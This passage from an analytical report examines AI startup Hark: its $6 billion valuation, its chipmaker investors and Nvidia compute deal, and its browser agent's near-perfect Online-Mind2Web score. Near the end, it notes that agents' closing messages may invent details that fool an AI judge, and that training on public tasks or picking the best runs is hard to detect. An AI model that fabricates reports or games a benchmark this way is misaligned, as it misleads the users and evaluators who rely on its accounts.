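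But Hark's need for cash explains only part of the price. In the median round, investors get roughly 23% of the company. If Hark had sold that share for $700 million, its valuation would have been about $3 billion. Its valuation reached $6 billion because investors accepted about half the usual stake.

Investors probably accepted the $6 billion valuation because other investors wanted the shares too. In its first-quarter edition, PitchBook (2026) wrote that venture capital had entered an "era of consensus deals", in which large funds with money to spend invest in the same few companies and push up prices. Hark's round fits that description, since investors offered more money than Hark accepted. Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that specializes in technology deals, also advised Hark, and part of a bank's job in a deal like this is to get several investors interested at once.

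Competition is a poor guide to value when nobody knows what a company is worth. Suppose ten funds make honest estimates of Hark's value, some too high and some too low. The fund with the highest estimate will offer the most, so the winner has probably overestimated, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Experienced investors can lower their bids to allow for it, but a fund afraid of missing the next OpenAI may not.

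Hark's valuation was high even for an AI company. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), which draws on startups that use Carta's software to track their shareholders, gives a median Series A valuation of about $300 million for companies that build foundation models and $55 million for startups outside AI. Hark's valuation was about 20 times the foundation-model median. It was also well above the $2 billion median pre-money valuation that PitchBook reports for Series D and later rounds, which companies usually raise after years of sales.

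PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) describes early deals as riskier but with more room for growth. From Series D onwards, results vary less, but investors do well only if the company is sold or goes public at an exceptionally high valuation. Hark's investors took the risk of an early deal at a late-stage price, so they have less of the room for growth that normally compensates for that risk.

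### What Hark would have to become

A worked example gives an idea of what they needed to believe. Its inputs are assumptions, not forecasts:

- Hark sells more shares in later rounds, which dilutes the Series A investors by 40%. Their 11.7% stake becomes 7%.
- Seven years after the round, a successful Hark is worth $60 billion.
- If Hark doesn't succeed, the investors get nothing.

Success would make the 7% stake worth $4.2 billion, six times the $700 million the investors paid. To break even on average, they would need a one-in-six chance of success, or about 17%.

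Breaking even after seven years would still be a bad result, because the investors could have put the money in the stock market. If they want an average return of 20% a year, $700 million has to grow to about $2.5 billion ($700 million × 1.2⁷). That is 60% of $4.2 billion, so they would have to think Hark is more likely than not to reach $60 billion.

The answer depends heavily on how large success would be. This table changes only that assumption:

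| Hark's value after seven years | Value of the 7% stake | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed for 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $2.1 billion | 33% | Impossible |
| $60 billion | $4.2 billion | 17% | 60% |
| $100 billion | $7 billion | 10% | 36% |
| $200 billion | $14 billion | 5% | 18% |

In the first row, Hark becomes five times as valuable as it was in May 2026. Even if that outcome were certain, its investors would earn only about 17% a year, which is below their target.

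At ten times annual revenue, a $60 billion company needs sales of $6 billion a year, or 25 million people paying $20 a month. PitchBook reports that SpaceX announced a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a four-year-old coding software startup, and its table of leading private companies includes six with a last known valuation of at least $60 billion. But the same report estimates that 5,674 American companies raised venture money for the first time in the first half of 2026. Hark's chances are presumably far better than an average startup's, since few startups can raise $700 million, but they would have to be enormously better to reach 60%.

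A 40% cut to the investors' stake is a plausible assumption, because Hark will probably need a lot more money to train its own models and make its own devices. For example, it could sell 20% of itself for $2.4 billion at a $12 billion valuation, and later 25% for $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation. The first sale would reduce the early investors' stake to 80% of what it was, and the second would reduce it to 75% of that, leaving 60%. Hark would have raised another $8.4 billion. If it needed less, the early investors would keep more of the company.

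An investor in Hark could fairly say that 20% a year is too strict. The calculation already includes the chance of failure, so requiring 20% on top of that means requiring a very good average result. At 12% a year, the chance needed for the $60 billion outcome falls from 60% to about 37%, which is still high for a company that had no product when it raised the money.

A better defense is that $60 billion underestimates what Hark could be worth. Adcock has talked about devices that replace phones and computers. A company that managed even part of that could be worth several hundred billion dollars, in which case a 5% or 10% chance of success would be enough for a respectable return. So the $6 billion price makes the most sense for someone who takes the most ambitious version of Hark's plan seriously. A popular assistant that runs on other companies' phones might be a fine business worth $5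 billion, but that would disappoint the investors who bought shares in May at a $6 billion valuation.

Investors can also sell some of their shares to other investors as soon as the price rises, if the company allows it. Carta describes such private sales as currently the main way for shareholders in most startups to get cash, since few of these companies are ready to go public. Someone who thinks Hark has a 5% chance of reaching $60 billion could therefore still buy at a $6 billion valuation, in the hope that someone more optimistic will buy at $15 billion next year. This can be very profitable for the investor, but it makes the price even less useful as an estimate of Hark's prospects.

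### Why the headline valuation can be too high

Another weakness of the $6 billion figure comes from the kind of shares Hark sold. Startup investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. If Forge's listing is right, Hark's preferred shares include a liquidation preference, which lets the Series A investors take back their $700 million first if the company is sold. Hark has not disclosed its terms.

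Because of that right, investors can pay a fair price for their own shares while the headline valuation overstates the worth of the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Hark has a 7% chance of being worth $60 billion, a 30% chance of selling for $2 billion, and a 63% chance of being worth nothing. (To keep the sum short, this leaves out later rounds and the time spent waiting.)

1. If Hark is worth $60 billion, the investors' 11.7% is worth $7 billion. A 7% chance of that is worth $490 million.
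2. If Hark sells for $2 billion, they take back their $700 million. A 30% chance of that is worth $210 million.
3. Together these come to $700 million, exactly what they paid.
4. The whole company, however, is worth 7% of $60 billion plus 30% of $2 billion, which is $4.8 billion.

The investors have not overpaid, but the $6 billion headline valuation is 25% too high because it prices the ordinary shares as if they had the same protection as the investors' shares.

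The best-known attempt to measure this effect is Gornall and Strebulaev's *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020), which covers 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion). They took the terms of each company's share classes from legal filings, then used a model to calculate what the company would have to be worth for the newest investors' shares to match the price paid. They also calculated what every other share class was worth on that basis.

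On average, the reported valuations were 48% above the researchers' estimate of fair value, and 14 of the companies were valued at more than double that estimate. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. After the adjustment, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion, so they no longer qualified as unicorns.

Some of the protections were much stronger than a right to get the money back. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 15% of the companies had guaranteed their newest investors a minimum return if the company went public. In 24%, the newest investors could veto an IPO if the price was too low, and in 30% they would be repaid before all other investors.

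The payments company Square raised money in 2014 at a $6 billion valuation, the same as Hark's. It went public a year later at a value of $2.66 billion, excluding the money raised in the offering, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Square had guaranteed a return to its last private investors, but not to holders of ordinary shares, so it gave those investors extra shares to make up for the fall.

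If Hark's valuation were too high by the study's average of 48%, the company would have been worth about $4.1 billion in May. The true gap may well be smaller, because many of the companies in the study had sold several classes of shares with different rights, while Hark had held only one known round with outside investors. Carta also reports that strong liquidation preferences are now close to their rarest in years, because founders of sought-after companies can refuse them. But a marketplace listing could leave out a guarantee or a veto. Hark's certificate of incorporation would normally show whether investors have such terms, and anyone can usually order a copy from the state where a company is registered.

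PitchBook warns of two other ways a headline can mislead. In some large rounds, investors pay different prices and the company announces only the highest. In others, the total includes money that investors had already promised, such as $15 billion of the AI company Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026. Forge's figures for Hark suggest that neither happened, since they show enough new shares at a single price to account for the whole $700 million.

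The Series A investors' protection may also weaken if Hark raises more money, because new investors will probably want a preference of their own, ranking equal to or ahead of the Series A. If Hark raised another $8.4 billion, as in the earlier example, a sale would have to bring in $9.1 billion before the Series A investors could be sure of getting all their money back. At that price, the ordinary shareholders, who include most of Hark's staff, would get nothing. The more Hark raises, the less they will gain from a modest success.

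### Other AI companies that raised money before a product

Hark's backers can reasonably point out that other new AI companies have raised more money at higher valuations with just as little to sell. Two of those companies are old enough that what happened after they raised the money is known.

Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a research company, in 2024. According to The Decoder, it raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, then another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation within months. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* also reported the $32 billion valuation. Excluding the new cash, the first investors' shares had risen about sixfold on paper. Hark's investors would make the same gain in the worked example if Hark became worth $60 billion after seven years.

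SSI had not released anything to cause that rise. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that even SSI's investors had seen little of its research, so Hark's investors, who saw a series of demos, may have had more to go on. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported in July that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake while SSI still had no product. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first model might be close and put the total raised at $7 billion. The $32 billion figure is about a year and a half old, and SSI may have sold shares at a different price since then, because the two rounds with known prices add up to only $3 billion.

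Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, is a better comparison because it has released products. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that it had raised close to $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before the investment, or about $12 billion after it. McKay noted at the time, in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*, that the company was around six months old and had not yet released a product.

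Thinking Machines Lab's first product was Tinker, a tool that helps developers adapt existing AI models to their own needs (Rumage, 2026, *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*). The company released the first model of its own, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling is a large model that anyone can download, and the company admitted that it was not the best available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*).

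That admission doesn't seem to have lowered the price much. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) put the round at $5 billion to $6 billion. The Russian business site rb.ru reported that the company was still preparing the round in November, by which time a third of its team had left (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). If the deal closes at $40 billion, shares from the 2025 round will have more than tripled in value.

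*A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a third company, whose valuation is closer to Hark's. The lab raised $1 billion in nine months and reached a $6 billion valuation with no product or customers. Hark had raised about $800 million by May, including Adcock's own $100 million, and had more staff.

Hark's valuation looks fairly ordinary next to those of these companies, though its terms were not especially generous to investors. The first investors in Safe Superintelligence got 20% for $1 billion, those in Thinking Machines got about 17% for $2 billion, and Hark's got 11.7% for $700 million. Sutskever and Murati had helped run research or technology at OpenAI before they started their companies, and a larger lab might buy either company just for its researchers. Adcock's strengths are different, and Hark also has to succeed at making and selling consumer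 devices, which neither of the other two has tried.

The comparison shows that Hark's investors paid roughly the going rate, but not that the rate was sensible, because all of these prices could be too high. Nearly all the gains are also unrealized. PitchBook points to 2021, when money was similarly plentiful and many startups raised more privately instead of going public. Many of those companies are now stuck, and the ones that couldn't raise money again have lost much of their value. PitchBook also expects a few companies to take most of the returns from AI, so even if AI does as well as investors hope, many of the companies they backed at high prices may disappoint them.

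Hark had not announced another funding round or share sale by early December 2026, so $6 billion is still its latest known valuation. Investors agreed to it before anyone outside the company could use Hark's software. The next investors will be able to see how many people use Hark Pro and how many pay for it. The ARK Venture Fund may publish a newer value sooner, since it lists Hark among its holdings and, as a registered fund, must periodically report what each one is worth. That value would be ARK's estimate, not a price paid by a new investor.

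## Why chipmakers invested and what Hark buys from them

Of the four chipmakers that invested in Hark, only Nvidia is a known supplier. Hark trains and runs its AI on Nvidia chips, and in late August 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia that would give it far more chips than it can currently afford. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm also make products Hark could use, but Hark hasn't mentioned buying anything from them.

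### What each company could sell

Nvidia makes the most widely used chips for training AI models, and much of the software that runs on them. In its August announcement, Hark listed four Nvidia products besides the chips: Megatron, for training large models; Dynamo, for running finished models; NVSentinel, which helps a large cluster keep working when chips fail; and training data from Nvidia's Nemotron collection. The more Hark builds around these tools, the longer it will take to switch to another chipmaker.

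Two Nvidia executives have publicly backed Hark's plans: Huang in March, and Nico Caprez, a vice president who works on AI infrastructure growth, in August. Caprez said that Hark's kind of AI "requires enormous computing infrastructure across training and inference" (inference means running a finished model). Both explained why Hark needs a lot of Nvidia's equipment, but neither said why Nvidia bought shares.

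AMD is Nvidia's main rival in training chips, so it has the most to gain from changing Hark's mind. The research firm Bernstein estimates that a Helios rack, a cabinet holding 72 of AMD's newest AI chips, costs about $7.33 million, compared with about $7.52 million for Nvidia's equivalent, the Vera Rubin rack (东方财富网, *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本*, 2026). A data center of the same electrical capacity would cost about 10% less with AMD's racks. Bernstein didn't compare how much AI work the two would do, so the cheaper one could still be worse value.

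AMD doesn't appear to have explained its investment in Hark. AMD Ventures says it has more than 70 portfolio companies and has invested over $2 billion in AI, an average of very roughly $30 million per company. If it invested that much in Hark, it supplied about 4% of the round, some of which Hark has presumably spent on Nvidia chips.

Intel is best known for the processors that run ordinary computers and servers. Servers built around Nvidia's B200 often contain Intel processors, so Hark may already be using some without having ordered from Intel. Vera Rubin racks come with Nvidia's own processor, Vera, so Intel has less opportunity to supply processors for them. Intel could supply a processor for one of Hark's home devices or manufacture a chip that Hark designed, but Hark has announced neither.

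Qualcomm is the most natural supplier for the devices. Its Snapdragon chips combine a processor with wireless connections and use little power, so many phones and some smart glasses use them. In an early announcement about its AI fund, Qualcomm (2018) argued that "intelligence is moving from the cloud to the edge", meaning from data centers to the devices people carry or keep at home. Hark's plan fits that prediction, but Hark hasn't said which chip its devices will use. Qualcomm probably invested a modest amount, since an entire AI venture fund that Qualcomm (2026) announced in February is at most $150 million.

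### From thousands of chips to a gigawatt

Hark was paying for Nvidia chips before it announced Nvidia as a shareholder. In March, Hark didn't say who was supplying its cluster of thousands of Nvidia B200s, due online in April. It almost certainly rented the chips, because Adcock's $100 million was too little to buy that many. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Thinking Machines Lab ordered 5,000 of the slightly newer B300s in May for $471.7 million, or about $94,000 each. At that price, $100 million would have bought just over a thousand.

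Renting chips spreads the cost over time. In August, the cloud provider BUZZ HPC agreed to supply a customer with 2,016 Blackwell Ultra chips, the family that includes the B300, for $350 million over five years, according to w.media's *HIVE’s BUZZ HPC secures five-year, US$ 350 million AI infrastructure deal* (2026). That is about $35,000 a year per chip, or $4 an hour. At the same rate, 2,000 chips would cost Hark about $70 million a year, and B200s should be cheaper because they are older. Adcock's money could have covered the rent until the Series A.

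Nvidia invested in Hark in May and partnered with it about three months later. Hark announced "gigawatt-scale compute capacity" on Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia hardware after the B200. Nvidia claims Vera Rubin can produce up to ten times as much AI output per megawatt as its earlier GB200 system, which could make Hark's assistant much cheaper to run.

Companies measure large data centers by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. FutureSearch puts 5,000 B300s at about 0.01 gigawatts. If Hark's B200 cluster draws about that much, a one-gigawatt data center would draw 100 times as much.

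Hark left out nearly everything that would show how firm the deal is. It gave no price, number of chips, location or start date, and didn't say who would own the equipment, who would pay for it, or whether Hark had committed to buying anything. "Gigawatt-scale" could mean a full gigawatt or only a good part of one. Adcock's quotation was nearly the same as in the May funding announcement, except that it now said Nvidia's platform, rather than the investors' money, would put Hark's AI "in people's hands quickly and at scale".

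### What a gigawatt would cost

Bernstein estimated in October that a one-gigawatt data center with Vera Rubin systems costs about $39.5 billion. Its 3,557 racks account for $26.8 billion of that, and the other $12.7 billion pays for land, buildings, power and cooling. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba) reports a higher figure from Foxconn's chairman, $47 billion, but he assumed $9.1 million per rack, the price Bernstein used before it cut its estimate by 17%.

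Hark has raised roughly $800 million, or 2% of the $39.5 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center. If Hark spent all of it on a proportional share of such a data center, it would get about 72 racks. The full gigawatt would cost more than six times Hark's $6 billion valuation in May.

The plan is still possible, because AI companies rarely pay for a large data center out of their own cash, and Hark could rent again. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of the older GB200 systems costs about $8.5 billion a year, and a landlord would add a profit. Even without that profit, $800 million would cover about five weeks.

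Somebody else could own the equipment and charge Hark only for what it uses. In August Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms to attract over $500 billion of outside money for AI computing, with income tied to usage (Motion and Mechatronics, *NVIDIA Partners With Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR*, 2026). Brookfield, one of the six, is also a Hark shareholder, but Hark hasn't said it will use the plan. Nvidia also helps individual companies that can't pay upfront. Converge Digest describes a cloud provider that plans to add 40,000 Nvidia chips under a six-year arrangement with revenue sharing and credit support for the provider.

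Borrowing would be harder for Hark on its own, since it had no product to sell until October. A lender could accept the chips as security, but only if they keep their value. TLDR Hardware's *Nvidia discloses stake in SpaceX, CoreWeave sells A100, OCP launches photonics standard* (2026) offers some evidence that chips can. The cloud company CoreWeave has renewed a contract for Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, until 2029. So a lender who repossessed Hark's chips could probably rent them to someone else.

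Hark could also build up slowly, but even 50 megawatts, a twentieth of a gigawatt, would cost about $425 million a year at Epoch's rate, more than half of everything Hark has raised. Nvidia announced a similar partnership with Thinking Machines Lab in March, for at least one gigawatt. FutureSearch's middle estimate is that Thinking Machines will have about 0.74 gigawatts by the end of 2028, including capacity from other suppliers. FutureSearch cites a shortage of money and the lack of a named site or power contract, and Hark has the same problems and has raised less.

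Most plausibly, Hark and Nvidia have agreed on a general direction, and Hark will rent a modest amount of computing capacity first. The rest would depend on Hark's next funding rounds and on how many people pay for its assistant. Until Hark names a site or says who will pay, the gigawatt is better read as a goal than an order.

### How an investment can come back as a sale

A supplier that invests in its own customer can end up paying for some of its own sales. People call this circular financing. With invented numbers, it works like this:

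1. A chipmaker pays $100 million for new shares in a startup.
2. The startup spends $60 million of that on the chipmaker's products, or rents them from a cloud company that buys them.
3. The chipmaker reports $60 million more in sales, which makes demand for its chips look stronger.
4. The startup now has more computing power and a well-known shareholder, which helps it raise more money and buy more chips.

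At this point nobody has paid for anything the startup makes. The accounting also makes the chipmaker's results look better, because the $60 million counts as revenue immediately. The $100 million counts as an investment, so it reduces profit only if the shares later lose value.

This misleads people who take the chipmaker's sales as proof that AI products are in demand. It also concentrates risk, because if the startup fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its stake in the startup.

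Suppliers have financed their customers for a long time. Carmakers lend people money to buy cars, and the demand for those cars is still real. The arrangement is ordinary business if the customer would have wanted the product anyway and can eventually pay for it out of its own income. Hark meets the first condition, since it was already renting Nvidia chips when Adcock was its only source of money. It is too early to tell whether it will meet the second.

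Nvidia would have a strong reason to encourage Hark if the gigawatt of computing capacity were actually built. The racks would hold about 256,000 GPUs, which alone would cost $14 billion at Bernstein's price of $55,000 each. Bernstein assumes that about 70% of what Nvidia charges for a GPU is profit, so Nvidia would make nearly $10 billion on them. If owning shares in Hark raised the chance of that sale by one percentage point, the increase would be worth about $100 million to Nvidia, possibly more than it invested.

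That calculation assumes Nvidia couldn't sell the same chips to someone else. If it can already sell every chip it makes, a sale to Hark adds little. Nvidia would still have a longer-term reason to invest, because Google and OpenAI now design their own AI chips. The more labs succeed without designing their own, the less Nvidia depends on the few large companies that might stop buying from it.

### Nvidia's larger deals

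Nvidia's relationship with Hark resembles several others that it has entered, most of them much larger and better documented:

| Company | Nvidia's investment | Nvidia-based capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hark | Undisclosed part of a $700 million round | "Gigawatt-scale" | Not announced |
| Thinking Machines Lab | "Significant", amount undisclosed | At least 1 gigawatt | From early 2027 |
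| SB Energy | $1.5 billion | 4.25 gigawatts at first | In phases from 2028 |
| SpaceX | Shares worth about $21 billion in June 2026 | About 1.44 million GPUs | By the end of 2026 |

The SB Energy deal shows how much Nvidia will do to secure a sale. SB Energy, which builds power plants and data centers, will own a data center in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia is investing in SB Energy and supporting the credit for the land, power and building shell (NVIDIA, 2026). In return, it will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment there. Nvidia could therefore lose money in more than one way if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent. But OpenAI has a very large number of users, and Nvidia disclosed its part in the deal. Hark could afford far more computing with similar support on a smaller scale than with its own money alone, though neither Hark nor Nvidia has announced any.

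Nvidia got its SpaceX shares by investing in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Musk later merged into SpaceX. TLDR Hardware reported in August that Musk had confirmed SpaceX would build its data centers only with Nvidia hardware. SpaceX's AI business was adding 660,000 GPUs in 2026, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). Like a circular deal, this combines a shareholding with exclusive sales, but SpaceX can also pay for the chips with money it earns from rockets and satellite internet. Nvidia still carries the risk of owning part of a customer, and the value of its SpaceX shares fell from about $21 billion at the end of June to about $17 billion by mid-August.

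The Bank of England is worried about the combined effect of such arrangements. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, its Financial Policy Committee called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones story, reports that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 and put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are leases and guarantees, which make it hard for outsiders to see who would bear a loss.

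Hark is far too small to threaten the financial system, but strain in that system could hurt it. Its gigawatt of data center capacity probably depends on other companies' financing. If lenders and data center owners became nervous about AI, they would probably pull back first from customers like Hark, which have big plans and little revenue.

### Why Hark is a mild case

Hark's backers have good replies to the suspicion that Nvidia simply bought itself a customer. Nvidia invested alongside AMD, and neither would want its money to strengthen the other's hold on Hark. The presence of both suggests that Hark kept its options open, at least in May. (This is weaker evidence about Intel and Qualcomm, because they could supply different parts of Hark's products without getting in Nvidia's way.)

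The sums are also tiny for Nvidia. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, or nearly $900 million a day. Even if Nvidia had supplied the whole $700 million and Hark had spent it all on Nvidia chips, this would have added less than a day's sales, so Nvidia can't have invested to make its own results look better. But a company that earns this much can afford to back dozens of startups without being sure about any of them.

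Most of Hark's named investors, including Parkway, do not sell chips. Brookfield is harder to classify because it is part of Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan and could one day earn money by owning the computers that Hark rents.

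## How far Hark builds its own AI

Hark raised its $700 million as a company that would train its own foundation models. Handoff, the first AI it showed the public, scores very well on a standard test of web browsing. But Hark almost certainly built Handoff on someone else's pre-trained model, and the company hasn't said whose.

### How Handoff works

Programs usually communicate through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or place an order without opening a web page. Few websites offer a public API, so an assistant ordering groceries or booking a table often has to use the pages made for people. Mehta reported in *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks* that Hark claimed Handoff could do this on sites such as Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn. In its August press release, Hark (2026) said it started with the web because,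 according to its internal research, 74.9% of computer use happens in a browser.

Adcock demonstrated Handoff by asking it for a bouquet with certain flowers and "some of the florist's choice". Mehta noted that the video shows only part of the process. Going by Hark's description and the way such agents usually work, the errand would run roughly like this:

1. Handoff starts a virtual computer, which is a simulated machine running on a server, with its own browser and files. The user can connect existing accounts, so the agent can shop as that customer.
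2. The browser opens the florist's site. The model receives an image of the page, along with the page's underlying structure, which identifies the buttons, links and text boxes.
3. The model chooses one action, such as clicking on the peonies or typing a number into a box.
4. The browser carries out the action and the page changes. The model looks again to check whether the peonies are in the basket or, say, a pop-up has covered the page.
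5. The model chooses another action, and the cycle repeats until the order matches the request.

The florist's choice is probably the hardest part, because the site may have no button for it. The agent has to decide whether to pick a mixed bunch, leave a note for the shop or ask the user.

Hark also told Mehta that its model predicts the next action, whereas large language models predict the next token (a small piece of text, often part of a word). The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because many web agents are language models that predict actions by predicting tokens, such as the word "click" followed by a position on the screen. Hark's model may produce actions more directly, but the claim alone doesn't show that it is a new kind of model.

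Accounts also differ on where Handoff does its work. Hark said in August that Handoff uses a dedicated virtual computer, and Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, reports that Hark runs these machines itself. But 何 (2026), in *Hark Pro 亮相主打隱私保護 AI 助理可直接操作電腦*, describes Hark Pro, the assistant that now includes Handoff, as working directly on the user's computer. The article mentions a small window in which users can watch the agent work. That window could also show a remote machine, so 何 may have misunderstood the design.

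### The test behind the headline score

Hark's main evidence for Handoff is a score of 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley created the test because they thought scores on earlier tests were too high.

In early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90% on an older test called WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested a deliberately crude agent that could only search Google, open a result and look for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. On a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web, it solved 22% overall and only about 3% of the hard tasks.

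The test started from 650 tasks in an existing collection, Mind2Web, but 47% of them no longer worked or had outdated solutions. The final 300 tasks consist of 167 of the originals, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related test and 75 new ones on busy websites. One task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Another is to open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin. Tasks that take a person up to five steps count as easy, six to ten as medium, and 11 or more as hard.

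Xue and colleagues then tested six agents. At least two people judged each run from its screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, and a third person settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator scored highest, at 61%, and four of the six scored around 30%.

Developers now run their own agents on the tasks and send in recordings. An AI judge called WebJudge checks the recordings first, and then people do. Careerflow, which became the benchmark's official human evaluator in July 2026, charges $3,500 to review all 300 tasks, according to its *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. The fee is the same whether the score is good or bad, but Careerflow depends on the developers for business.

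In November 2026 Handoff was still first in Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard. This table adds some results from elsewhere, including several from an April list by Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*:

| System | Success rate | Who judged the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Blink | 100% | Careerflow's reviewers, for Blink's own announcement |
| Hark's Handoff | 97.7% | Human reviewers, for the leaderboard |
| Yutori's Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | Human reviewers, for the leaderboard |
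| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Its developer's own AI judge |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI, with a judge that looks at screenshots |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Unclear; Hark cited the score |
| OpenAI's Operator | 61.3% | Human reviewers, for the 2025 paper |

Handoff leads Navigator by a single task, 293 to 292 out of 300. An agent with a true success rate of 97.5% would fail 7.5 of 300 tasks on average, and about 95% of the time it would fail between three and 13. A gap of one failure is therefore too small to show which agent is better. A reviewer who changed their mind about one borderline run could erase the lead.

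Handoff completed every easy and hard task, and failed seven medium ones. Navigator failed about five medium tasks and three hard ones. The difficulty levels only count the steps a person needs, so an eight-step medium task on a badly designed website can easily be harder for an agent than a 15-step hard task on a simple one.

The lead over GPT-5.4 is about 15 tasks, which is too many to attribute to luck, but part of it could come from how the runs were judged. Steel.dev reports that human reviewers gave an earlier version of Navigator 78.7%, while WebJudge gave it 64.7%. The raw data behind OpenAI's score isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can have Careerflow's reviewers judge the same runs.

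The software around a model also affects its score. Steel.dev lists 90.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 using a tool called Agent Browser Protocol, while Hark's comparison lists 84.1% for Opus 4.8, a later version. Differences in judging may explain some of the gap, but Anthropic's models can probably do better than Hark's comparison suggests.

(Careerflow's table also gives 57.3% to ACT-2, a system that uses GPT-5.4. The scores at all three difficulty levels are identical to those of the same developer's 2025 system, so this is probably a copying mistake.)

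Hark called its result the "top-ever score" on the benchmark, and it is the highest on the leaderboard Careerflow displays. But six months earlier, Jain (2026) had announced in *Online Mind2Web* that Blink, another browser agent, had completed all 300 tasks. Blink isn't on the displayed leaderboard, though Careerflow says it reviewed every one of Blink's runs. Hark could reasonably ignore a result that wasn't on the leaderboard, but "top-ever" is hard to defend without mentioning it.

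### What a near-perfect score leaves out

A test can hardly separate systems when several of them score 97% or more. The few remaining failures may come down to an awkward website or a strict reviewer. The same thing happened with WebVoyager, where scores of nearly 90% looked impressive until a harder test came out. Handoff could likewise score lower on a harder successor to Online-Mind2Web.

Online-Mind2Web also leaves out some of what makes errands difficult. Xue and colleagues removed websites with strong protection against bots, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that visitors solve to prove they are human. This was sensible, because the benchmark can't measure how well an agent navigates a site that blocks it. But if a ticket site blocks Handoff, it can't buy the concert tickets a user asked for.

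The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, tells developers in its published rules to leave out the agent's closing message because it may contain made-up details that lead WebJudge to pass a failed run. So the test mainly measures whether an agent reached the right page and did the right things there. An agent could find the cheapest flight but tell its user the wrong price, and the recording might still look like a success.

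The maintainers also ask developers not to train on the tasks, but this is difficult to enforce because the tasks are public and a recording doesn't show what a model was trained on. A recording also doesn't show whether the run was the agent's first attempt. There is no sign that Hark broke the rules or picked its best runs, but a test with secret tasks would be better evidence for its claim that Handoff can work out websites it has never encountered.

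Reliability is another gap. A 97.7% success rate means about one failure in 43 tasks, so someone who gave Handoff three similar errands a day would see a failure roughly every two weeks. A failure may be fine if the agent reports that it is stuck, but much less so if it orders the wrong thing. A single score also doesn't show whether the agent can complete the same errand every time. Princeton University's separate leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability.

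Hark does not appear to have published a result on OSWorld 2.0, a harder test of computer use. Since Online-Mind2Web covers only websites, there is little public evidence of how well Handoff would use desktop programs. Neither test measures Hark's larger promise, an assistant that remembers its user and anticipates what they need.

### The claims about speed and price

Hark said Handoff was faster than its competitors and that it could offer the agent at less than a tenth of their token price. AI companies usually charge developers for each token a model reads or writes, and an agent that looks at page after page uses a lot of them.

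VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product* reported that Hark had measured its rivals' speed in its own testing environment and that nobody had independently checked the results. Testing every model in the same environment is a fair start, because it keeps conditions such as the internet connection equal. But Hark had presumably spent months tuning that environment for Handoff, and a rival might be faster in its own product, with software designed for it.

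The price advantage could well be real. A model that only has to browse the web can be much smaller than one that also writes software and proves theorems, and smaller models cost less to run. But the cost of an errand also depends on how many tokens it uses. If Handoff's tokens cost a tenth as much but it used three times as many, an errand would cost 30% as much. With $700 million, Hark could also sell tokens below cost for a while to attract users.

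Even careful groups miscalculate these costs. In October, Princeton's leaderboard team said it had double-counted some models' tokens and so reported twice the correct cost for those models.

Hark also chose which models to compare with its own, and VentureBeat pointed out that it left out OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5, both newer than the models in the comparison and better at using computers. Hark compared accuracy with GPT-5.4 but, Mehta reports, compared price with the newer GPT-5.5. There may be an innocent reason, such as a lack of published benchmark scores for the newer models. Even so, Hark didn't show in August that Handoff was better than the best models then available.

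### Whose model is underneath?

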